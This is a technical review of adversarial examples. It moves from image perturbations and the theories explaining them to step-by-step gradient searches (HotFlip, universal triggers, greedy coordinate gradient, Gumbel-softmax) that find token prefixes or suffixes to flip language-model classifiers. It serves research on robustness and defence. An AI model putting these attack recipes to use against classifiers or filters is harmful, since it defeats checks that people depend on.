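A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate misclassified 99% of the images after they were altered with a step of 0.25. That is a large step, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, so people can still read them. A neural network tested on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, a step of 0.007 changed the label given by GoogLeNet, another leading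 network.

### One perturbation for most images

If the direction of a change matters more than the image it starts from, a single perturbation might work on many images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016; conference version 2017), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues added one fixed, barely visible pattern to natural images, and leading networks misclassified most of them.

The review *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes their algorithm, which goes through a set of training images, building up a single perturbation. For each image that the perturbation doesn't yet fool the network on, the algorithm calculates the smallest extra change that would push the image across the nearest decision boundary, and adds it to the perturbation. If the total exceeds the size limit, the algorithm shrinks it to fit. It makes several passes, until the perturbation works on the desired share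 of the images. Different runs can produce quite different patterns that all work, and a pattern made for one network often fools others.

Adding the same perturbation to any input of a linear filter changes the score by the same amount, but it was a surprise that a single perturbation could also change a neural network's classification of many different images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attributed this to the network's decision boundaries, which run in related directions near different images, so the same perturbation can move many of them across a boundary.

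### The patch

All these attacks change every pixel slightly. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) instead changed a small area as much as they liked, producing a colourful sticker that anyone can see. When they put one on a table next to a banana, the classifier labelled the scene a toaster with 99% confidence.

To make a patch p for a target label, the attacker looks for the p that maximises

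the average of log P(target label | image with p applied)

over many training images, positions and transformations such as rotation and scaling. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of attack methods, notes that the patch also worked on networks the attacker had no access to, and after printing. Averaging over positions and transformations is what lets the patch survive a camera, because the attacker can't control the angle or distance of the photograph.

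The adversarial patch is the closest image counterpart of an adversarial prefix. The attacker optimises both over a collection of examples, and both leave the original content intact, occupy a small part of the input and work on inputs the attacker has never seen. Brown and colleagues pointed out that people could share a patch online for others to print, and that defences built against small perturbations might not stop a perturbation as large as a patch. A prefix has the same two advantages. However, a patch is optimised to work in many places in the scene, while a prefix always comes first.

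### How linear are neural networks?

Goodfellow and colleagues had two kinds of evidence for their explanation besides the success of their attack. When they moved an image step by step along the sign of the gradient, the scores for the ten digits changed in nearly straight lines. Adversarial examples also appeared along a long stretch of the path, as expected if such examples fill broad regions.

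Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether linearity accounts for transfer. They made adversarial digits using a neural network and ran two simpler classifiers on them. When the network and the linear classifier were both wrong, their answers matched 84.6% of the time. With an RBF network, whose score depends on how close an image is to a stored pattern, agreement was 54.3%. The researchers concluded that networks trained on the same task learn similar, roughly linear functions, but conceded that this doesn't explain every shared mistake.

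*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind the linear explanation and describes it as falsified. Many networks divide the space of inputs into regions within which the score is exactly linear. If the linear explanation holds literally, an image and its adversarial version should be in the same region. They were in different regions, and the path between them crossed significantly more regions than a path in a random direction.

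That conclusion is right about strict linearity, but a path made of many short straight pieces can still be close to a straight line. The effect of larger steps is a better test. In a linear classifier, a step 16 times as large moves the score 16 times as far, and the error rate should approach 100%. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) reports that the error rate on ImageNet stayed between 63% and 69% for steps from 2 to 32 brightness levels. Attacks that recalculate the gradient after each small step are also stronger than the one-step method, though recalculating would gain nothing if the score were linear. Linearity therefore explains why an attack that needs little computation works as well as it does, but the strongest attacks also exploit curvature.

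It also doesn't explain why training produces weights that are so easy to exploit. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) proposes that the decision boundary tilts in directions along which the training images hardly vary, until it passes very close to those images. The tilt causes few errors on ordinary data, so ordinary training does little to correct it.

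### Predictive features that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues offered a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). Images contain faint patterns that people don't notice or don't use, but that go with the correct label in new images as well as in the training data. A network trained only for accuracy uses any pattern that helps it predict the label, so an attacker can change its prediction by altering these patterns without changing what a person sees. On this view, the network has learned something true about the data, and the mistake is to expect it to rely on the same evidence as people do.

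In their main experiment, they took training images, assigned each a random wrong label, and altered each one slightly so that a network would give it that label. They then trained a new network on the altered images with the wrong labels. To a person, nearly every example in this training set is mislabelled. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The new network classified 62.0% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 94.1% for normal training and 10% for guessing.

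In a harder version, every image of one class received the label of the next class in a fixed order, so a network that learned from the visible content would consistently give wrong answers. The new network still got 33.4% right. It could have learned this only from the perturbations, so they must have contained patterns found in ordinary images of the target classes.

People may be able to recognise some of these patterns. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reported that averaging the perturbations that several networks produce for one image removes much of the noise and reveals recognisable shapes, including a frog. Other perturbations work by masking features of the original object. The study doesn't rule out other causes of the networks' errors.

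Crawford and colleagues argue that predictive features explain only some adversarial examples. They trained four more copies of a network on the same data, from different random starting points. All the copies should learn the patterns that predict the label. If a perturbation changes the original network's answer but barely changes the average output of the four copies, it probably works because of an accident of the original network's weights. They call such cases "adversarial bugs".

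The share of bugs depends heavily on how much the attacker may change:

| Largest change per pixel | Accuracy under attack | Share of successful attacks that barely moved the copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

"Barely moved" here means the copies' output shifted by less than a tenth of the typical difference between ordinary images of the two classes. The cut-off is arbitrary, and Crawford and colleagues accept that the two kinds probably form a continuous range. Agreement among copies is also only indirect evidence of what a perturbation contains.

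Two further tests make the distinction more convincing. The first repeated the relabelling experiment with adversarial examples designed not to affect the copies. The new networks scored 11.3% and 7.8%, no better than guessing, so they had learned nothing useful about ordinary images from these perturbations. The second test applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to the same examples, and about 86% of them returned to their correct label. Ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's label about 95% of the time.

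Some adversarial examples seem to use no predictive feature, but mainly when the attacker is tightly restricted. When the attacker has more freedom, the same search produces examples that rely almost entirely on features that other networks share.

### Does high dimension make them inevitable?

A third group of theories attributes adversarial examples to the number of input dimensions, through an effect called concentration of measure. In a cube with very many dimensions, any region that fills at least half the volume comes close to almost every point in the cube. If a classifier labels less than half of all possible images "cat", then almost every image it labels "cat" is close to one it labels something else, and a small change is enough to change the label.

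Shafahi, Huang and colleagues turned this into a theorem in 2019. Let n be the number of inputs, γ the average squared change per input, and U the highest probability density that images of the class reach anywhere in the cube. The probability that an image of the class is misclassified, or can be after a change of size γ, is at least

1 − U · e^(−πnγ) / (2π√(nγ)).

As n grows, the exponential term shrinks towards zero and the probability approaches 1 for any classifier. This holds only if U stays bounded, which means the images of a class must be spread fairly evenly through the cube.

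In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) checked whether real images meet this condition. They used photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and pictures from ten AI image generators, each at several resolutions. For each class, they aligned a box with the main directions of variation and calculated the smallest volume it needed to contain all the images. They wrote this volume as e^(−λn), so a larger λ means a more tightly packed class.

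For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96, which means the typical width of the box in each direction fell from about 45% of the brightness range to about 5%. The density U therefore has to grow at least as fast as e^(λn). The theorem requires πγ to be larger than λ, but πγ is at most about 0.0003 for realistic attacks. The theorem's lower bound on the probability is therefore negative and guarantees nothing.

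A weakness of the measurement is that it needs more images than each image has inputs, so the researchers rotated, cropped and filtered a few hundred originals per class, or a few thousand at most, to produce at least 30,000. The real classes are surely wider than the boxes measured this way, but at 96 × 96 pixels the boxes would have to be about 18 times as wide in every direction for the theorem to apply.

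Larger images could still be vulnerable even though the theorem fails, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also attacked 192 trained networks. These covered four architectures, four training or defence methods and four resolutions for each of the three image sets. At each resolution, they took the most robust network and measured the average squared change per input needed for the attack to succeed on 90% of correctly classified images. From 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, the change needed fell about 6-fold for the food images and more than 20-fold for the generated images. Forcing a particular wrong label took more change than causing any error, typically two to four times as much by the same measure.

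These figures help show how weights change with image size. If networks divided their weights among the extra pixels, the required change per pixel would stay constant. If the overall length of the gradient vector stayed the same, the required squared change per pixel would fall by the same factor as the number of pixels rose, 39-fold here. The results lie in between, so larger images give the attacker an advantage, but a smaller one than the simplest linear argument predicts. The total squared change over the whole image rose. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the advantage comes from geometry, the distribution of real images or the design of the networks.

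### Features that share space inside the network

The linear explanation attributes adversarial examples to many small effects that add up across the input. The superposition explanation attributes them to small effects that add up inside the network. A layer with 20 numbers can store 20 features in perpendicular directions without any of them affecting the others. If most features are absent from most inputs, the layer can store many more by letting their directions overlap. Each feature then slightly activates the others, and the network learns to subtract a small amount from each one to cancel this interference.

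Suppose one feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 30 others. In an ordinary input, two of the 30 are present at strength 1, so the feature receives a false activation of 0.2, which a correction of 0.25 removes. An attacker who activates all 30 at strength 0.2 produces a false activation of 30 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.6, more than twice what the correction can cancel. Each of the 30 changes is weak, and most are unrelated to the feature under attack, which would explain why adversarial perturbations look like noise.

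Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this with small networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer led the networks to store more of them and become more vulnerable, except for one dip in vulnerability where the features formed opposite pairs. Conversely, training networks on attacked inputs led them to store fewer features per dimension and cut the interference between features by about half.

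The evidence from ResNet18, a real image network, is less direct because nobody knows how to adjust superposition in such a network. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. These reconstructed the activity of robust networks more accurately, which suggests less superposition. An attack with many steps raised the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, but the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step, raised it only to 128. If the one-step attack also fooled the network, then an attack can succeed without activating many more features at that stage.

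Superposition is compatible with the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. Interfering features are still useful, so a network trained on perturbations that activate them could learn something about ordinary images. Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples, but their experiments support only the weaker claim that it is one cause.

### Classes that accept almost anything

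Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all images that a network accepts as members of a class. They started from random noise and adjusted it step by step until the network's confidence in a class such as "cat" passed 90%. They collected many such images and estimated how many independent directions the set varies in.

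For a standard network on CIFAR-10, the set of images assigned to one class had about 3,060 of 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of one class had about 10. On ImageNet, the network's set had more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, and the photographs had about 20. CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, produced equally large sets for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters. If the images a network classifies as cats fill nearly all of the space of possible images, every picture of a dog must be close to one of them.

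As this theory predicts, the more robust of 18 existing CIFAR-10 classifiers accepted sets of images with fewer dimensions. Random images were also further from those sets. The most robust network's sets still had about 250 dimensions. Some of the images it accepted looked like the animals they were supposed to show, but only in its lowest-dimensional classes.

The correlation is clear, but the two measurements aren't independent. If a small change turns any noise image into a "cat", the collected cats will be almost as varied as the noise they started from. The high dimension may then result from the network's sensitivity rather than cause it. Salvatore and colleagues also derive the link between dimension and distance from a simplified model, in which filling every dimension reduces the squared distance from about 500 to about 50. The standard attack on CIFAR-10 can change each pixel by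 up to 8/255, which gives a squared distance of at most about 3. The simplified model therefore shows the trend but doesn't explain how close real adversarial examples are to the original images.

### From pixels to tokens

The fast gradient sign method can't produce a usable text because the smallest possible edit to a text adds, removes or replaces a whole token. Biggio and colleagues had already met this problem with PDF keyword counts, which must be whole numbers. They chose the allowed change that best matched the gradient's direction, and searches for adversarial prefixes use the same idea.

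The linear argument also changes form for text prefixes. The effect of changing every input a little, as an image attacker does, depends on the average size of the weights, while a short prefix makes only a few changes of any size, so its effect depends on the strongest tokens available. Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy filter was so easy to beat because it had a few very strong good words that a spammer could use after finding them.

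For the same reason, the theorems about high dimension don't apply to text. They concern tiny distances in a continuous space, and a longer text doesn't allow the attacker more tokens. A large vocabulary does help the attacker, because 50,000 tokens give 125 trillion possible three-token prefixes and the attacker needs only one that works.

The explanation based on predictive features carries over to text most easily because it doesn't require a continuous space. A word can correlate with a label in the training data without bearing on the true answer, and text classifiers rely on such words. The transfer of triggers between models also supports this explanation. "Championship" greatly reduced the accuracy of all three inference models that Wallace and colleagues tested, so an accident in one model's weights is an unlikely cause. A string that works on a single model but fails on retrained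 copies would be a better candidate for what Crawford and colleagues call a bug.

Superposition should apply to language models too, because their internal vectors are continuous even though their input isn't. Tens of thousands of tokens can't all have perpendicular embeddings of a few hundred numbers each, so some must overlap. But an attacker can reach only the internal states that some sequence of tokens produces, and Gorton and Lewis tested only toy networks and an image classifier. Salvatore and colleagues expect their result to extend to language, where they think an enormous number of meaningless strings probably lead a model to predict any given next token. Testing that would require a way to count strings, because their measures of dimension work only on inputs that vary continuously.

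## How a search finds the tokens

An attacker who has a model's weights can calculate which direction to move each prefix token's embedding to lower the score. But the attacker submits text, and the model looks up each token's embedding in a fixed table. Nearly every point in the embedding space corresponds to no token. Search methods differ mainly in how they use the calculated direction to choose a real token.

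### A step that lands between tokens

A toy classifier with two-number embeddings and a vocabulary of three tokens shows the problem. Suppose the prefix is one token, the favourable review after it stays the same, and the log-odds score for "favourable" depends on the prefix embedding (u, v) as

score = u² + v.

The threshold is 0, so the attacker needs a negative score.

| Token | Embedding | Score |
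|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 0) | 1 |
| tin | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.25 |
| mango | (−1, 0) | 1 |

The attacker starts with "the", where the gradient (2u, 1) is (2, 1). A step of 0.1 times the gradient, in the direction that lowers the score, leads to (0.8, −0.1). No token has that embedding, and rounding to the nearest one leads back to "the". A step of 0.3 leads to (0.4, −0.3), which rounds to "tin" and flips the decision. A step of 1 leads to (−1, −1), which rounds to "mango" and achieves nothing. The attacker doesn't know in advance which of the three step sizes will work.

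### Estimating the effect of a swap

For each token in the vocabulary, *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) estimates how much the loss would change if that token replaced the current one.

The estimate treats a token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per vocabulary item that is 1 for the token present and 0 everywhere else. Swapping token a for token b lowers entry a from 1 to 0 and raises entry b from 0 to 1. If the loss L were a straight line in these entries, it would change by

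∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a.

The model gets the embedding by multiplying the one-hot vector by its embedding table, so each of these derivatives equals a token's embedding multiplied by g, the gradient of the loss at that position. The estimated change is therefore

(e_b − e_a) · g,

the difference between the two embeddings times the gradient.

In the toy example, the attacker can use the score in place of the loss because the two rise and fall together on a single text. Swapping "the" for "tin" changes the embedding by (−0.5, −0.5), so the estimate is −0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = −1.5, close to the true change of −1.25. Swapping "the" for "mango" changes the embedding by (−2, 0), so the estimate is −4, but the true change is 0. The gradient approximates the score well only near "the", and "mango" is too far away. An attacker who relied on the estimates alone would pick "mango", even though it doesn't change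 the score. Later searches therefore use the estimates only to shortlist tokens, then run the model on each one.

Testing every possible swap in a three-token prefix with a vocabulary of 50,000 would take 150,000 runs of the model for each text. HotFlip estimates the effect of every swap from one forward and one backward pass.

Ebrahimi and colleagues built the method to change characters inside a text, and attacked a classifier that sorted news articles into four topics. Replacing "mood" with "mooP" in an article about Soweto changed the article's label from world news, at 57% confidence, to science and technology, at 95%. By changing up to a tenth of the characters, they made the classifier give a wrong label with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of articles. People's accuracy at the same task fell by less than two percentage points.

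Swapping whole words was much harder. Replacing "good" with "bad" changes what a review says, so swaps were limited to near-synonyms of the same part of speech. One or two such swaps could fool a sentiment classifier on only 2% of the reviews it had classified correctly. A prefix largely avoids this problem because it leaves the review's own words unchanged, so the attacker can put almost any token in it.

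### One prefix for many texts

Wallace and colleagues used the same estimate to find a single prefix for a whole collection of texts. To make a classifier call favourable reviews unfavourable, their search works like this:

1. Put a neutral prefix, "the the the", in front of a batch of favourable reviews.
2. Run the classifier, compute the loss for the label "unfavourable", and average its gradient over the batch at each of the three positions.
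3. At each position, estimate the effect of every allowed token in the vocabulary and keep the 20 that should lower the loss most.
4. Go through the positions from left to right. At each one, run the classifier on the batch with each of the 20 candidates and keep the candidate with the lowest loss.
5. Take another batch and repeat from the second step until the prefix stops improving.

One pass takes about 60 runs on the batch in addition to the gradient calculation.

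Averaging the loss concentrates the search on reviews that the prefix has not yet flipped to the wrong label. If s is the log-odds of the correct label, the loss for the wrong label is log(1 + e^s), and its slope is q, the probability that the classifier still gives to the correct label. A review with a q of 95% therefore has nearly the largest possible influence on the average gradient, while one whose q the prefix has already pushed down to 2% has almost none.

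In the fourth step, the search can keep several partial prefixes at each position instead of one, a method called beam search. This helps when a word is useful only in combination with a later word, because a search that keeps only the best option would drop the first word before trying the second. Wallace and colleagues found that beam search helped considerably against question-answering models but made little or no difference against classifiers. Testing more candidates per position greatly improved the attack on a sentiment classifier, which fits the toy example, where the token with the best estimate was not the best token.

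The starting point hardly mattered. Several random starts ended at a similar loss, so many different prefixes must work about equally well.

A search can also take a step and round to the nearest token, but this has been found to be slower. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on favourable film reviews, which the classifier got right 91% of the time without a prefix. A three-word prefix found by stepping and rounding lowered its accuracy to 68%, and one found by the candidate search lowered it to 9%.

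Wallace and colleagues attacked small networks from before 2019, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. Besides "zoning tapping fiennes", their search found "comedy comedy blutarsky", which has the opposite effect. It made the classifier label unfavourable reviews as favourable, reducing accuracy on them from 86.6% to 23.6%. In natural language inference, single words such as "nobody" made the models misclassify almost all entailed pairs. For contradictory pairs, the five best words reduced accuracy by only 8 to 19 points on average.

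Some other kinds of model require changes to the search. ELMo, a language model from 2018, gives a word a different embedding in each context, so there is no fixed table of word embeddings to search. Wallace and colleagues searched over characters instead, and the four-character string "u^{b" reduced an ELMo-based classifier's accuracy on favourable reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%. With models that split words into pieces, the tokenizer may split the prefix differently after the attacker turns the chosen tokens back into text. The search therefore has to convert the prefix to text and back after each swap, though with three to six tokens this rarely affected the result.

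### How much the gradient contributes

Random guessing shows how much of this success is due to the search. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, drew 256 random word sequences, kept the one that hurt the classifier most, and compared it with a prefix from Wallace and colleagues' search. The table gives the accuracy that remained:

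| Texts attacked | No prefix | Random, 3 words | Gradient, 3 words | Random, 8 words | Gradient, 8 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable reviews | 89.0% | 49.2% | 18.9% | 41.6% | 15.5% |
| Unfavourable reviews | 82.6% | 32.8% | 9.1% | 20.1% | 2.9% |
| Entailed pairs | 89.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Neutral pairs | 86.5% | 17.4% | 0.1% | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| Contradictory pairs | 79.8% | 61.5% | 47.2% | 50.8% | 23.0% |

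A search can produce the largest effect, the collapse on entailed pairs, without using the gradient. So many words change the prediction from entailment to another label that 256 random guesses are bound to include a few. The gradient makes a real difference for reviews and contradictions. Three words chosen with the gradient did more damage to the sentiment classifier than the best of 256 random eight-word sequences.

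### Greedy coordinate gradient

The most common gradient search in current work on language-model classifiers is greedy coordinate gradient, a 2023 algorithm. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, adapted it to classifiers by making it minimise the cross-entropy loss for the wrong label. It also shortlists tokens with HotFlip's estimate but tests them differently. In each round it

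1. calculates the gradient at all ten positions of the added sequence,
2. shortlists the 256 most promising tokens for each position, which gives 2,560 possible swaps,
3. picks 128 of these swaps at random and runs the classifier on each, and
4. makes the one swap that lowers the loss most.

Wallace and colleagues' search revises every position in turn, using one set of gradients. Greedy coordinate gradient makes only the single swap with the largest gain and then recalculates the gradient, so its estimates never rely on a gradient that an earlier swap has made out of date. It also picks the swaps it tests at random from the whole shortlist, because a fixed top 20 could consist of tokens like "mango", whose estimated gains are large but wrong.

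Howe and colleagues placed the tokens after the text, as a suffix, and ran a separate search for each text, which is much easier than finding one sequence for all texts. Their random baseline draws ten random tokens, runs the classifier, and repeats with ten new tokens until the decision flips or it reaches the limit of 1,280 draws. Ten rounds of greedy coordinate gradient use the same number of classifier runs, plus ten gradient calculations.

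He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, provide recent figures for undefended classifiers. They trained three language models to classify film reviews from IMDB and attacked each on up to 100 reviews with ten-token suffixes. These are the attack success rates:

| Classifier | Random tokens, up to 500 draws | Greedy coordinate gradient, 10 rounds |
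|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | 73% | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters | 98% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 93% | 97% |

Classifiers hundreds of times larger than those of 2019 still fail on nearly every review when the attacker can tailor the suffix. For two of the three models, searching with the gradient beats guessing by a handful of reviews at most.

Guessing works this well because the attacker gets many tries at each text. If a random suffix has a 1-in-200 chance of flipping a given review, the chance that at least one of 500 suffixes flips it is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. Repeated guessing doesn't help in the same way with a universal prefix, because the same random prefix has to flip most of the reviews. The gradient therefore matters most for universal prefixes and for classifiers that are hard to fool.

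These rates shouldn't be compared directly with those from 2019. Besides the tailoring, another difference is that He and colleagues drew random tokens from the whole vocabulary except special tokens, without excluding words that express an opinion. Success also depends heavily on the set-up. With ten rounds of the same attack on the same review collection, Howe and colleagues had a median success rate of almost 100% against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% against the largest, which has 12 billion parameters. One possible reason for the difference between the studies is that He and colleagues' classifiers calculate the score from the model's internal state at the last token, which the attacker chose, whereas Howe and colleagues' inputs have a fixed "Answer:" after the suffix. The section on training classifiers to resist covers how success grows with the computation the attacker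 uses.

### Searching with mixtures of tokens

Another family of methods makes the choice of token continuous, so that ordinary gradient descent works. Each position holds a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary, and the search adjusts the weights. A common version is the Gumbel-softmax relaxation. For each position the attacker keeps one adjustable number W_v per token v, adds random noise n_v, and calculates the token's weight as

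P_v = exp((W_v + n_v)/τ) / (sum of the same expression over all tokens).

The position's embedding is the average of all the token embeddings with these weights. The noise makes the search try different tokens. Many tokens share the weight when the temperature τ is high, and lowering τ concentrates nearly all of it on a single token. When the search ends, the attacker keeps the token with the largest W_v at each position.

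The last step, rounding to a real token, is the weak point. In the toy example, a mixture of 80% "tin" and 20% "mango" has the embedding (0.2, −0.4) and a score of −0.36, lower than that of any real token. Gradient descent will find such mixtures, but the attacker can't submit them. Rounding to "tin" raises the score to −0.25, which is still below the threshold here, but in a real model rounding could raise the score enough to undo the attack.

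Early results gave little reason to prefer mixtures. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (2018) compared a greedy search that picks replacements directly with a method that uses this relaxation to train a network to choose which words to replace. The greedy search did best on both word-based classifiers tested.

Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, applied the relaxation to language models that classify a text by choosing between label words such as "yes" and "no". They looked for a single suffix to work on five tasks, from sentiment to physical reasoning. Their search can't use the label words. It subtracts the probability that the model gives each label when given no text, so that a built-in bias toward "yes" isn't mistaken for an effect of the suffix. It also rewards spread-out weights to avoid settling too early, and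 can penalize unlikely text.

Adding a four-token suffix, such as "dash OleDb dangling haste", reduced Qwen2-1.5B's accuracy by 17 points from 91% on sentiment and by 28 points from 77% on paraphrase recognition. On physical reasoning and natural language inference, accuracy fell by only about 6 points. These drops are modest compared with those Wallace and colleagues found, but a single suffix had to work on five tasks.

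Soor and colleagues report that the triggers of Wallace and colleagues did almost nothing in the same setting, causing no loss on sentiment and a 3-point loss on paraphrases. The comparison is weaker than it looks because they describe the older method as moving the embeddings and then rounding to the nearest token, a variant that Wallace and colleagues tried and set aside. When the prompt included four solved examples, the older method did slightly more damage on paraphrases than the new one, 41 points against 37. It is also odd that the temperature falls only from 1.0 to 0.9. A token whose W is 2 higher than another's has 7.4 times its weight at the start and 9.2 times at the end, so any real sharpening has to come from growth in the W values.

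### What extra length adds

Adding tokens usually makes a prefix stronger. Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022), in *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, attacked a classifier that flags unfair clauses in online platforms' terms of service. It recognised about 80% of the unfair clauses in their test set. Three added tokens reduced that to about 60%, and eight reduced it to as little as 13%. They tried placing the tokens at the beginning, middle and end of each clause, and the beginning worked best.

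Longer sequences sometimes do worse. In Song and colleagues' tests of the older search, five words cut accuracy on favourable reviews to 10.7%, while eight words cut it only to 15.5%. Soor and colleagues' suffixes reduced sentiment accuracy by 17 points with four tokens but by only 12 with ten. An attacker could pad a good five-word prefix with three words that have almost no effect, so the best eight-word prefix should be at least about as strong as the best five-word one. A weaker result therefore points to a failure of the search and shows little about the classifier. Each extra token multiplies the number of possible prefixes by the vocabulary size, but the search still tests only a few dozen candidates per position.

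Longer insertions are also easier to notice. Xu and colleagues asked 19 people to find the altered clause among four, and the participants generally did so more reliably when the insertion was longer.

### Prefixes that read like English

The prefix "zoning tapping fiennes" clearly doesn't belong in a review. Song and colleagues found that its words appear on average 14 times in the classifier's training data, compared with 6,700 times for the words of ordinary reviews. The simplest way to make a prefix less noticeable is to restrict the vocabulary the search can use. Xu and colleagues' search often picked word fragments and special tokens, which readers took for spelling errors. Excluding these made the attack slightly weaker, but people found the altered clauses less often and more slowly.

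Song and colleagues used a text generator to write the prefix. Their generator turns a list of random numbers into a short phrase. These numbers vary continuously, so the attacker can use the gradient to adjust them. The generator outputs discrete words, so the attacker also needs a method such as the Gumbel-softmax relaxation to pass the gradient back through them. The search has to stay near its starting numbers, because distant ones produce garbled text. It runs from 256 starting points, and the attacker picks the phrase with the best combination of damage and fluency, using GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to measure fluency.

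The generated phrase "combined energy efficiency" reduced accuracy on unfavourable reviews from 82.6% to 20.0%, while "vividly riveting soar", found by the older search, reduced it to 9.1%. With eight-word prefixes, accuracy fell to 8.6% for the generated phrase and 2.9% for the older search. The gap between the methods was wider on favourable reviews, where three-word prefixes reduced accuracy to 43.0% and 18.9% respectively. When people compared the prefixes in pairs, 78% of their answers picked the generated phrase as more natural, and 11% picked the prefix from the older search. When they judged whole texts one at a time, they rated 44% of texts with a generated phrase as natural, compared with 23% of texts with a prefix from the older search and 83% of unaltered texts.

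Fluent prefixes are more likely than gibberish to change the correct label because they have meaning. For entailed pairs, Song and colleagues' search found "a man stabbed his son", which reduced accuracy to 0.03%. But adding this prefix to a hypothesis introduces an event that the premise doesn't mention, so the premise no longer entails the hypothesis, and the classifier may be right to change its answer. The sentiment results are less likely to have this problem because the search excluded a list of opinion words, although the list evidently didn't include "riveting".

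The grammar and fluency filters that Arockiaraj and colleagues introduced in May 2026 make the same problem worse. They kept Wallace and colleagues' search but allowed only candidates that fit common patterns such as adverb, adjective, noun. They also penalised prefixes with a high perplexity under GPT-2, meaning text to which the language model assigns a low probability. The resulting prefixes include "irredeemably disgusting garbage", and the best of them reduced accuracy on favourable reviews from 91% to 4%. Prefixes such as "fearlessly captivating vulnerability" reduced accuracy on unfavourable reviews from 89% to 12%.

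These are strong numbers, but the search could use opinion words. A rave review that opens with "irredeemably disgusting garbage" is at best mixed. Even "bad bad bad", which involved no search, left only 38%, and a random search that found "pointless sooooo lifeless" left 11%. The experiment shows that the filters can produce grammatical phrases, but it's poor evidence of how easily neutral words can fool the classifier.

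The part-of-speech patterns probably did more than the perplexity penalty to make the prefixes read like natural phrases. The penalty is 0.00005 per unit of perplexity, so raising a prefix's perplexity from 900 to 6,600 adds only about 0.3, while the classifier's loss ranges from 0 to about 5. A random search produced "save, crummy, slob" with the penalty but no patterns, and "rapidly inadequate spaceship" with the patterns but no penalty.

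Requiring fluency weakens an attack less than a comparison of the two searches suggests, at least when the attacker has many candidates to choose from. Among Song and colleagues' 256 eight-word phrases for unfavourable reviews, fluency and damage were almost unrelated (correlation −0.08). Ignoring fluency in the final choice lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 8.6% to 7.7%, but raised the chosen phrase's perplexity about ninefold.

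## How a few tokens move the score inside a neural classifier

A prefix's effect on the score depends on how the classifier combines tokens. The simplest neural classifiers average the token embeddings, so every token counts equally. Most current ones use attention, which can give three tokens more weight than hundreds of others. Calculations with invented numbers illustrate how much this helps an attacker.

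### Averaged embeddings

When a classifier averages the embeddings, its score is the average of the tokens' separate contributions, because applying the weights to each embedding before averaging gives the same result as applying them afterwards. Suppose that each of the 20 tokens in a favourable review contributes +0.5 and that the threshold is zero. Three prefix tokens that contribute c each change the score from 0.5 to

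(20 × 0.5 + 3c) / 23,

which is below zero only if c is below −3.33. If the review has 200 tokens, c has to be below −33.3.

Both reviews score 0.5 and have the same margin, but the longer one needs prefix tokens ten times as strong. Averaging therefore dilutes the attack as the text gets longer. This doesn't happen in a linear spam filter, because it adds up the word weights without averaging them.

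The size of the embeddings limits how much a token can contribute. If the strongest token contributes −5, the best three-token prefix is three copies of it, and that prefix flips reviews of up to 29 tokens. Because an average ignores order, the same tokens work equally well at the end of the review.

### One attention layer

The transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, uses a weighted average instead. At each position it calculates a query vector q. Each token j has a key vector kⱼ, which determines how much attention it gets, and a value vector vⱼ, which is what it contributes. The weight of token j is exp(q · kⱼ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. The layer's output at that position is the average of the values with these weights.

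To see what a prefix does, write P for the sum of exp(q · kⱼ) over the prefix tokens and X for the same sum over the text. The output is then

(sum of exp(q · kⱼ)vⱼ over the prefix + sum of exp(q · kⱼ)vⱼ over the text) / (P + X).

The share of attention that the prefix draws is a = P/(P + X). Dividing the first sum by P and the second by X turns each into a weighted average of its own, and the output becomes

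a × (average over the prefix) + (1 − a) × (average over the text).

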